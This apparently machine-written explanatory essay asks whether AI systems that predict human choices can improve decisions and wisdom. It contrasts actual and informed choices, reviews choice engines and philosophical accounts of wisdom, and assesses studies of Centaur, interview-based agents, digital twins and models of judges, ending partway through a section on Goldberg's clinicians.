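# Whether an AI That Predicts Human Choices Improves Human Wisdom

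## What does it mean to say that predicting choices improves judgement?

Choice prediction means estimating from data what a person will or would choose. Online shops and film services have long used it to decide what to show their customers. Some economists and lawyers now propose a more ambitious use, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system would work out what a person would choose with full information and a clear head, then guide the person towards that choice. Supporters hope this would improve decisions about pensions, cars or schools while leaving everyone free to choose otherwise.

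The proposal belongs to behavioural economics, which studies the mistakes people regularly make, but it also draws on decision theory (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty) and on old questions about well-being and wisdom. Predicting a choice, improving a choice and improving the chooser are different achievements that are easy to confuse. A music service can correctly predict that a listener will replay last night's album without improving the choice or the listener. A navigation system can find a driver a better route without improving the driver's sense of direction. A good driving instructor improves the driver's own skill.

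### Actual choices, informed choices and the error between them

*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed version of the idea. It starts from the fact that people make mistakes, some of them serious, and also want different things. The nudge, behavioural economics' favourite remedy, addresses the mistakes but mostly ignores the differences in what people want. A nudge changes how a choice is presented and leaves every option open. For example, when an employer enrols workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, savings rise. Whether the savers are better off depends on where the money came from. They may have run up credit-card debt or given up trips to see their ageing parents, and no dataset records how much those trips were worth to them.

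To state the problem exactly, Ludwig and colleagues write D for the actual choice, which is what a person does choose with the information, attention and errors they have. X stands for the person's preferences and circumstances, and U(D|X) for the utility of the choice, a number for how good it is given X. D* is the informed choice: what the same person would choose with all the information feasibly available at the time, a full grasp of the situation and careful thought. The choice error is the difference:

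ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

Much of the disagreement about when to interfere with other people's choices then comes from different assumptions about the error, ε. Economists who rely on revealed preference, the principle that what people choose shows what they want, assume that ε is zero, or close enough to zero that nobody should intervene. Those who nudge assume that ε has the same sign for everybody, for example that all workers save too little. Or they assume only that the average error is large and has a known sign, and accept that some people will end up worse off. Recommender systems, the software that suggests films and products, offer people what similar people have chosen. Their designers implicitly assume that the error averages zero once the system has accounted for the features of the person and the choice, so that people choose correctly apart from some noise.

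Assumptions about how people choose matter for policy. *Paternalism After Behavioral Economics* argues on welfare grounds that the case for coercion is stronger when all or most people err, and that there is good reason to leave people alone when they differ from one another but are well informed and unbiased. The policy choice is harder when people differ and also err in different directions.

Three workers have the same pension plan. Ruth saves 3 per cent of her salary, Omar 6 and Joan 9. If each thought through how much to save with the information available, Ruth would save 8 per cent, because her employer matches what she puts in. Omar would stay at 6, and Joan would drop to 4 and pay off her credit card first.

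| Worker | Actual choice (D) | Informed choice (D*) | Choice error (D − D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3% | 8% | −5 points |
| Omar | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| Joan | 9% | 4% | +5 points |
| Average | 6% | 6% | 0 |

A perfect predictor of actual choices outputs 3, 6 and 9. Following these predictions as advice would leave Ruth and Joan exactly as wrong as they were, and anyone who checked only the averages would miss their errors. A campaign to save more would move Ruth towards the right choice but Joan further from it.

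In this example, more accurate predictions lead to worse advice. If the system has poor data and cannot tell the three workers apart, it predicts the average, 6 per cent, for each of them. Workers who follow that prediction miss their informed choices by 2, 0 and 2 percentage points, about 1.3 on average. The recommender's assumption holds here, because the errors average zero among workers who look alike to the system. If the system has data good enough to predict each worker exactly, advice that repeats those predictions misses by 5, 0 and 5 points, about 3.3 on average. Other numbers would not always give this result, but Ludwig and colleagues warn more generally that where behaviour contains mistakes, an algorithm that predicts the behaviour more accurately may only amplify the mistakes.

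### Algorithms as thought partners

Ludwig and colleagues therefore want algorithms that move each person's D towards D*, rather than ones that forecast D and report it back. They call the target "reflective equilibrium", a phrase from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls used it in discussing moral judgement, for the state in which a person's principles and their considered judgements about particular cases fit together. Ludwig and colleagues apply the phrase to everyday decisions and keep mainly the notion of a considered judgement.

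Their model is a pension scheme that involved no AI. In Save More Tomorrow, which Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004, an investment consultant offered help to 315 employees of a company, and 286 accepted. The consultant's software usually produced the highest savings rate the plan allowed, and the average worker who saw that figure did nothing. So the consultant first asked people how much they were willing to save, and capped the advised increase at 5 per cent unless they volunteered for more. Of those who met the consultant, 28 per cent accepted an immediate increase, 56 per cent chose to begin at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent did not raise their contributions.

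That spread of answers is decent evidence that one piece of advice does not suit everyone, but weaker evidence that anybody reached D*, because nobody measured what these workers would have chosen on full reflection. Someone like Joan, who ought to save less, would at best be among the 16 per cent.

Ludwig and colleagues expect algorithms to do the consultant's job more cheaply, and in some respects better. Algorithms can help by explaining things. In New York City, 47 per cent of people who received a court summons for a low-level offence failed to appear, and a redesigned form with the time and place near the top cut that figure by 7 percentage points. A language model can now rewrite such a form in seconds. Algorithms can also make forecasts that people make badly for themselves, such as their risk of losing a job or how long they are likely to live. And they can point out mistakes in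 someone's reasoning. In a classic experiment, students imagined an airline that had spent 90 per cent of its budget on a new plane when a competitor brought out a better and cheaper one, and 85 per cent said they would spend the rest. When Ludwig and colleagues gave the problem to GPT-4o, a language model, it advised ignoring the money already spent. They leave open whether students who saw that advice would choose differently.

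None of this help comes from predicting a choice. The summons result came from a clearer form, and a forecast of job loss is a prediction about the world, which the worker then has to weigh. The same goes for their best evidence that people can learn to decide better. In a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, training that included repeated simulator practice with feedback on errors reduced their non-lethal use of force by 23 per cent. The officers practised making decisions themselves, without being shown what they would choose if informed.

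Ludwig and colleagues define reflective equilibrium by the choice a person ends up with, however they reached it, so a person may leave much of the reflecting to an algorithm. They acknowledge a trade-off between saving people mental effort and the benefits of having them take part, and they treat the balance as a design choice. They also admit that they need a way to tell when someone has reached equilibrium. As an imperfect start, they suggest checking whether the choice stays the same under new framings and suggestions.

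### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who wrote *Nudge* with Thaler, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from regulation. His *Brave New World?* (2024) defines a choice engine as a tool, usually online, that uses information people give about themselves and their preferences to make one or more recommendations. He favors choice engines because uniform measures fit a varied public badly. Calorie labels, for example, seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them, though helping the second group is a central purpose of the labels. Home energy reports save households money on average, yet some people would pay not to receive one. Sunstein concludes that a measure can have a good average effect and still reduce welfare, and that treating people individually might avoid this.

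Cars are his main example. Many buyers show present bias, giving too much weight to present costs and too little to later ones. In one study he cites, buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4 per cent, as worth only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. A choice engine could ask what a buyer cares about in a car, add the running costs, and mark the options Good, Better and Best. How strongly it should steer the buyer is a separate decision. An engine for pensions might offer a plain menu, put extra clicks and "are you sure?" questions in front of high-fee plans, or block every plan but one.

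The standard behind the recommendations is close to D*. Sunstein thinks the amount of detail an engine shows should depend on what people would want "if they were to make an informed choice, free from behavioral biases". In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he adds that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement. In his newest statement of the case, *Liberal AI* (2026), he appeals to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended free choice partly because individuals know their own situation best. He argues that engines can respect that freedom through personalisation while making up for missing information and bias.

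Sunstein acknowledges that an engine might rely on a few crude cues such as age and income, or have biases of its own, and that its owner might use it to exploit customers. He also allows engines to count harm to third parties, for instance by pricing each ton of carbon emissions at 100 dollars. An engine that does this unasked is no longer estimating what the buyer would choose when informed, unless the buyer happens to care about emissions to just that degree. Counting the harm may still be a good idea, but it has to be justified on grounds other than predicting the buyer's informed choice.

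A sharper objection concerns who decides what an unbiased person would want. *Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute's reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that the engine necessarily does, because something has to sort a person's departures from the ideal into errors and genuine tastes. This is true of an engine that infers the answer from people's behaviour, but an engine that asks people and lets them correct it need not decide for them. A passage of Sunstein's own supports the objection to engines that infer. He notes that calling present bias a mistake assumes that a car's buyer today and its driver ten years later are one person, whose interests count equally at both dates. He reasonably accepts this assumption, but it is a philosophical premise that no amount of purchase data could supply.

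### What "full information" means

Ludwig and colleagues introduce D* as the choice that maximises utility, then describe it as the choice a person would make when informed and careful. They treat these as the same choice, but they can differ. People can have all the facts and think hard, yet still get the arithmetic wrong or reject a good option because of a fear that the facts don't remove. And if "utility" means how well someone's life goes, philosophers dispute whether even an ideal adviser, an imagined, fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person, would be the final authority on it.

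"Full information" also has two senses. It can mean every relevant fact, including facts that nobody could have known (the strict sense), or only what could have been known when the choice was made (the feasible sense). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) quotes Descartes as reserving complete knowledge of the truth of all things for God. Suppose Omar puts his 6 per cent into the pension, and two years later a freak flood leaves him in desperate need of cash. In the strict sense, a fully informed Omar would have kept his money where he could withdraw it. In the feasible sense, 6 per cent is still the right choice, because nobody could have known the flood was coming.

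Ludwig and colleagues intend the feasible sense. They write that reflective equilibrium is not omniscience, and that a decision does not become a bad one because later events change the pros and cons or because experience changes the person's tastes. This makes the target much easier to reach, but the target can also move. For example, it depends on how many hours of reading count as feasible for a worker with two children. And if an algorithm can estimate Omar's risk of losing his job, that estimate becomes part of the information he could have had, so his D* may change when someone releases a better model.

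### Expected utility and Bayesian updating

A person with feasible information still faces uncertainty, and decision theory has a standard account of how to choose under it. One half of the account is expected utility. The person lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a number for how good it would be, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each option. The best option has the highest total.

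Suppose Omar has a spare 1,000 dollars, which he can lock into his pension or keep in an ordinary account. He has a 20 per cent chance of losing his job this year. On a scale from 0 to 100, he rates the pension at 100 if he keeps the job and 20 if he loses it, because he could not get at the money. He rates the ordinary account at 80 if he keeps the job and 70 if he loses it. The pension scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 and the account scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78, so he should choose the pension.

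The other half is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Omar's firm announces a hiring freeze. Among 100 workers in his position, 20 would lose their jobs and 80 would keep them. If 60 per cent of those who lose their jobs see a freeze first, that is 12 workers. If 20 per cent of those who keep their jobs also see one, that is another 16. So 12 of the 28 workers who see a freeze lose their jobs, which puts Omar's risk at about 43 per cent. At that risk, the pension scores about 66 and the account about 76, so he should now keep the money within reach.

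Ludwig and colleagues do not spell out the probabilities behind their U, but the natural reading of D* in the feasible sense is the option with the highest expected utility after updating on everything available. Calculating this requires Omar's valuations and also probabilities about his firm. A record of his past choices contains neither directly. It shows only what he chose after combining the two, well or badly.

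*From Data to Wisdom* (Eduardo, 2026) treats Bayesian inference, prediction and decision analysis as separate steps, and argues that a well-computed probability does not by itself justify an action. It also distinguishes wisdom from maximising expected utility, because wisdom includes examining the goals and values used in the calculation.

### Accounts of wisdom

Philosophers disagree about what wisdom is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that the wise person grasps something about living well. Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom in Theology*, divides this into three kinds of knowledge. First, the wise person knows what matters for well-being. If two sisters have nursed a grudge for years, the one who comes to see that family peace matters more than her pride is the wiser. Second, the wise person knows where they stand in relation to what matters. A man who rightly values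 friendship but hasn't noticed that his selfishness is driving his friends away is foolish. Third, the wise person knows a way to achieve what matters, unlike a sage who praises tranquillity but has no idea how to attain it.

A system that delivers D* would mostly help people work out how to achieve what matters. It might also help them see where they stand, if it is good at reading their records. It would help less with knowing what matters, because D* depends on the person's own preferences, and a careful, well-informed sister could still prefer her pride. Grimm also argues that wisdom extends beyond the self, so that a wise person who cared only about their own well-being would be close to a contradiction in terms. The definition of D* does not require such concern for others.

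Some philosophers hold that wisdom is a kind of understanding, and that a person who merely accepts someone else's advice on how to live well falls short of it, because they could not explain the advice or adapt it for a friend in a different situation. If these philosophers are right, Ruth could follow a recommendation to save 8 per cent and benefit from it without becoming wiser.

An older tradition holds that wisdom is knowing the limits of one's knowledge. In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi declares that no one is wiser than Socrates, who then questions politicians, poets and craftsmen and finds that they claim to know things they do not know. Knowing one's limits fails as a full definition of wisdom, because many people correctly believe that they are not wise, and a beginner in philosophy can admit to having no answers without being wise. Many Western and Chinese accounts still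 include humility as one part of wisdom. This suggests that a choice predictor and the person using it should at least be able to identify cases where its estimate is worth little.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) treats humility as part of a larger theory of wisdom. It argues that wisdom is what people use on intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. A problem can be intractable because of its goals. Two values may have no common scale, as when Joan weighs her pension against visits to her parents, or the outcome may change what the person wants, as having a child can. A problem can also be intractable because nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes. This can happen when nobody can list the outcomes, when tiny differences at the start have huge effects later, when the process keeps changing, or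 when the situation lies far outside past experience. Finally, an optimal answer may exist but take an impossible amount of computation to find.

On this theory, people handle such problems with strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers. They include rules of thumb ("avoid the worst case"), stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as risk scores. These strategies often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". So people also need metacognitive strategies to seek out missing inputs, decide which object-level strategy to trust when two disagree, and check that the result makes sense. Intellectual humility and looking for other people's perspectives are both metacognitive strategies. In one of the article's examples, Daphne, a leading cardiologist, uses a risk-scoring algorithm as one input among several. She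 realises that a junior colleague knows more than she does about a patient's history, asks for his view, considers whether it fits this unusual case, and adopts it.

In these terms a choice predictor is an object-level tool, like Daphne's risk score, and wisdom is knowing when to rely on it. The theory also raises two problems for the notation. If values share no scale, there may be no single option that maximises utility, and if a choice changes the chooser's preferences, it is unclear whether the system should estimate D* for the person before or after the change. *Imagining and building wise machines* is an opinion article and reports no experiment of its own, though the two levels it describes draw on several psychological models of wisdom that overlap considerably. The philosopher Jason Swartwood doubts that psychologists measure what philosophers mean by wisdom, since wisdom is an ideal,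 which data alone cannot define.

Wisdom can also be understood as consistency. On this view, an agent is wise to the degree that its values, beliefs, plans and actions are each internally consistent and consistent with one another. It believes what its evidence supports, plans according to its beliefs and acts on its plans. This view appeals to people who want to build wise systems because they can look for inconsistency. But it would also count a brilliant villain as wise if his wicked plans fit his wicked values. Defenders of the account therefore give the greatest weight to agreement between an agent's values and those that humanity would endorse on reflection. That rules out the villain, but the account of consistency now includes a substantial claim about which values are good.

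The accounts differ, and a system that passed on one of them could fail on another. Each of them, though, asks for more than a correct forecast of behaviour. To get from such forecasts to human wisdom, a supporter of the proposal has to establish four claims, and each can fail even if the ones before it hold:

1. Choices can be predicted. From records of Ruth, Omar and Joan, a system can arrive at 3, 6 and 9.
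2. Informed choices can be inferred from them. The system can get to 8, 6 and 4, although its records contain only 3, 6 and 9.
3. Informed choices are good ones. Joan's life goes better at 4 per cent, and her agreement after careful thought is reason enough to believe it.
4. Receiving them makes people wiser. Having taken the advice, Ruth would judge better the next time, including on a question that the system had never seen.

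## How accurately can AI systems predict what people choose?

The claim that a system can predict people's choices is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can compare each prediction with what the person then does. Reported results range from impressive to barely better than a generic guess. This range comes partly from real differences between systems and tasks, and partly from how researchers score the predictions.

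### How a language model becomes a choice predictor

Most recent systems start from a large language model, which gives a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Researchers describe a choice in text that stops just before the answer, such as "You can press J or K. You press". The probabilities the model then gives to J and K are its prediction.

Researchers can improve on the raw model's predictions by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning means training the model further on records of other people's choices, so that it gives higher probabilities to what people did. In prompting, researchers leave the model unchanged but give it information about one person, such as an interview transcript or several hundred survey answers, then ask it to answer a question as that person would. The result is called a simulation, an agent or a digital twin of the person.

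### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict participants' responses in psychology experiments. They collected 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session in plain language, from the instructions to the last button press. In one common type of experiment, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and gradually learns which pays better. The researchers kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained new ones equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the originals. They named the resulting model Centaur.

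Researchers trained Centaur, a version of the language model Llama, on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, averaged over all choices. Lower is better, and a coin flip between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for established cognitive models, which are equations psychologists wrote for particular tasks. A model would score 0.44 by giving every actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, and 0.56 by giving every one about 57 per cent. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment, but its advantage on any single choice was modest.

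Centaur kept its lead on some experiments outside its training data. In one, which replaced the spaceships of a familiar task with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the cognitive model 0.61 (lower is better). In another, which added a third slot machine to a task that had used two, Centaur scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98. On logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. A score of 1.65 is equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of only 19 per cent.

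Centaur's input includes every earlier choice that the participant made in the session, and someone who has pressed J nine times may well press it again. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from such patterns. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on some tasks when they left the task out of its input, and it fell behind on others when they removed the choice history.

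In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks that Centaur predicts best and replaced each task description with an instruction to output J every time. A model that followed this instruction would have stopped matching the participants' choices. Centaur still predicted those choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. When the researchers removed everything except the list of button presses, it still beat them on two. Centaur did best with the original text, though, so the description helps somewhat.

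Using people's habits to forecast their actual choice, D, is legitimate because people have habits. It helps much less with a choice that someone makes once, such as which pension to join, because there is no series of earlier choices to learn from.

Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than producing a sequence of human-like choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a game in which one option pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swap halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most turns, but if it plays the game itself, it never switches. When Centaur played with only its own earlier choices to go on, it adapted weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. This is a weaker test because it compared Centaur with a simulated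 learner rather than with people. A card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on did compare it with people, and a simpler model written for that test beat Centaur both at predicting their choices and at imitating them.

Binz and colleagues had run a check of this kind on a slot-machine game and found that Centaur's average winnings (54.1 points) matched people's (52.8). Namazova and colleagues looked at the same game turn by turn and found that people shifted from trying out the options to sticking with the better one, but Centaur did not. Both results can be true because a player can win about as much as people do while making choices in a different way.

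Much of this criticism concerns whether Centaur explains the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A forecaster of D doesn't need to be more than such a model. Good prediction also doesn't seem to require fine-tuning on millions of choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a rival method in which a language model with no fine-tuning writes readable programs that predict choices as well as Centaur or better.

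Centaur would also be of limited use to an adviser because it does not model any particular person. Its training data mostly omit participants' ages, personalities and incomes, and it predicts a stranger's choices from what that person has already done in the same experiment. It cannot predict Ruth's savings rate from the facts of her life.

### Interview-based agents and normalised accuracy

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to model particular people. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and their views on society. They then filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, and repeated these measures two weeks later. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026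 model from Anthropic, and prompts it with different amounts of information about each person.

The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Park and colleagues withheld each person's answer to the question being predicted, and removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. Even so, participants directly stated the answer to about one in ten scored questions in their interviews.

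Earlier reports of this study put the agents' accuracy at 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is a normalised figure, not the share of answers that the agents got right. Suppose Ruth answers ten questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to eight of them. If an agent built from her interview matches seven of her original answers, its raw accuracy is 70 per cent and its normalised accuracy is 70 divided by 80, or 87.5 per cent. Dividing by 80 adjusts for Ruth's own inconsistency, since it seems unfair to mark the agent down for missing answers that she would not repeat herself.

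Normalised figures can also make a system look better than it is. In the study by Park and colleagues, people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the table divides each score by 79.5 to give the normalised figure. But predicting the sample's most common answer for everybody would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, without any information about the individual. In the table's last column, 0 therefore means no better than predicting the most common answer, and 100 means as good as the person's own repeat.

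| Prediction method | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Progress from the most common answer to the person's own repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Agent with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

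An agent given no information about the individual achieves a normalised accuracy of 75 per cent. Adding the interview closes half the gap between that score and how consistently people repeat their own answers, and the interview and surveys together close two-thirds of it.

A model can match a person's answers more often than the person does, because it can leave out their random wavering. Suppose Omar is unsure about a set of yes-or-no questions and says yes to each with a probability of 80 per cent every time he is asked. If he answers the set twice, his answers will agree on an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the questions. A model that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80 divided by 68, or 118 per cent.

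The agents did much worse at predicting what people did with money. Participants played five games that involve sharing, trusting or cooperating, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions by agents with only demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average, and those by agents with the interview and surveys were off by 0.29, so two hours of conversation and a long survey did not improve accuracy. Predicting the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money is at stake. If so, an AI adviser may struggle to learn from conversation what people will do with their savings. Five laboratory games are limited evidence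 about pensions, but they are the part of this study closest to a financial choice.

### Digital twins on new questions

A group based mainly at Columbia University has run a harder test of individual prediction. It started from *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reported that digital twins reached 87 per cent of people's own consistency on questions held back from the twins. But those questions came from well-known surveys and experiments, so a language model may already have read about how people answer them.

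For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring by algorithm to willingness to share misinformation. They gave each person's earlier answers to GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to predict their answers to the new questions. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, where the error is the gap between the predicted and actual answers as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

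| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers get. Using people's full set of answers instead of demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. It did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had AI twins that gave higher answers.

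Two systems can have the same average error but differ in how well they rank people. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Joan save 3, 6 and 9 per cent. A system that predicts 6 for each of them misses by 2 points on average and gives no way to rank them. A system that predicts 5, 8 and 11 also misses by 2 points on average, but it ranks them perfectly. The second system would help a bank that wants to know which customers save most, though it would still overestimate how much Ruth saves by 2 points.

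Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person rather than across people for each question. Most people trust their family more than a stranger, so a twin that reflects only this common pattern will give answers that correlate with almost anyone's across questions. The correlation across people is the better test of whether a system has learned anything about Ruth in particular.

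Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original dataset. The highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232. Twins that used Centaur did worse than those that used GPT, although the researchers say this may be partly due to how they formatted the questions. The twins were also more alike than the people they copied, and on average their answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the person they copied. They tended to be more accurate for people with more education and income, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use them to advise the people whom mistakes would hurt most.

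The results of Park and colleagues are more encouraging on some of these points. Their agents with only demographic facts matched a generic agent more often than they matched the real person, as Peng and colleagues would expect. Agents given the interview and surveys matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the generic agent 64 per cent. A newer model probably accounts for some of the improvement, because GPT-4o corrected some of the distortions less well when Park and colleagues tried it. The choice of questions may also have helped. Their survey questions concern politics, religion and family, which are close to what people talk about in a life interview, while the Columbia questions were often further from anything the person had already answered. The two studies differ in model, questions and scoring, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

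The difference between familiar and new choices is clearest with defaults, which are preselected options such as automatic enrolment in a pension. The Columbia twins strongly favoured the default in a classic published experiment, but showed no such effect in a new experiment where people did. The likely explanation is that GPT-4.1's training text included the published result. New choices matter most for an adviser, and a good score on a famous experiment is weak evidence of how well an AI predicts them.

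### Group averages

Predicting how a population will answer is a separate task from predicting any one member's answer. Suppose 60 per cent of a town's voters will vote for a new library. A system that predicts a yes from every voter is right about 60 per cent of them but wrongly forecasts a unanimous vote. A system that assigns yes and no at random in the proportion 60 to 40 predicts the town's vote exactly but is right about only 52 per cent of the voters. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of behaviour, accordingly ranks models separately on predicting populations and predicting individuals.

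Current systems predict the choices of groups fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual training records. On opinion surveys, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 80.9 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 76.8 per cent for a statistical model that uses demographics. On new questions, about 4.7 per cent of respondents would have had to change their answers for the predicted and actual percentages to match. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did better, at 3.7 and 3.3 per cent. But groups often answer similarly, which makes them easier to predict. On another set of questions, using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for the system.

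Older models with individual data did less well. In the Columbia studies, the twins' average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, so researchers learned about as much from all the twins as they would have from ten real people. Agents can also overestimate the size of effects even when they rank them correctly. In the five experiments run by Park and colleagues, the agents with the most information ranked the effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically predicted effects nearly five times too large.

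Forecasts like these could help a government decide which version of a pension letter to test first, but they don't identify the workers who, like Joan, are already saving too much.

### When people change their answers

Normalised accuracy divides out changed answers as noise, but some of them occur because people change their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, the years of life they stood to gain and how much they drank before their diagnosis. The researchers analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session.

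When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the case involved more trade-offs. People who weighed more features were also less consistent, and people who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent. The people who seem to deliberate most may therefore be the hardest to predict, which is a little worrying for anyone who wants to predict considered choices.

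Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in the rule behind each person's answers. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how closely the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, though only slightly on average. Some people changed much more than others, mostly those who also gave inconsistent answers.

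This instability made prediction worse. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and rules both shifted than for people who were stable in both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a small, old language model that the researchers trained on everyone's choices together. For the unstable group, the individual models also became less accurate as time passed after training, clearly so for three of the four sessions used to train them. These changes occurred within days, among laypeople deciding hypothetical cases. Pension choices span decades, so a model has far more time to go out of date.

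Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a system should follow their later choices, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues argue that a record of choices cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

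### Scoring against the actual choice

These tests all score a prediction by whether it matches what people actually chose or said. None of them measures informed choices, so none can show how close a system comes to D*. A system that estimated D* very well could even fail them. For example, the informed choices of Ruth, Omar and Joan are 8, 6 and 4 per cent. A system that predicted those numbers would miss their actual choices by 3.3 points on average, while one that predicted 6 per cent for everyone would miss by only 2.

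This problem arises with the Columbia twins, which tended to correctly answer factual questions that the people they imitated got wrong, and to choose more rationally than people do. Peng and colleagues call this hyper-rationality and count it as a distortion, which is right if the aim is to predict D. Some of those answers may have been closer to what the person would have said if they had known the facts, while others may have been textbook answers the model would give no matter whom it was imitating. To find out which, researchers would have had to give the participants the missing facts and time to think, and then ask them again.

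## When does a model of a person's choices judge better than the person?

When a model wrongly predicts what someone will choose, its prediction can still be better than the person's choice. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly with experts who repeatedly make the same kind of judgement. They train a statistical model, called a model of the judge, on a person's past judgements, without any information about which were right. In many studies, the model has been more accurate than the person.

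The explanation depends on the difference between noise, which is random scatter in judgements, and bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Suppose Ruth, whose informed choice is to save 8 per cent, sets her savings rate on three different days and picks 1, 3 and 5 per cent depending on her mood. A model of her choices would give 3 every time. Statisticians often measure error by averaging the squared misses. This average equals the bias squared plus the variance, which measures the scatter. Ruth's choices score 27.7 and the model scores 25, so the model is slightly better. Now suppose Omar's informed choice is 6 per cent and he picks 4, 6 and 8. His error is 2.7, and a model that always gives 6 has none.

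### Goldberg's clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on their results on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The patients already had clear diagnoses of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings.

The questionnaire gives 11 scores for each patient. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then measured the accuracy of the psychologists and the formulas by correlating their ratings with the diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

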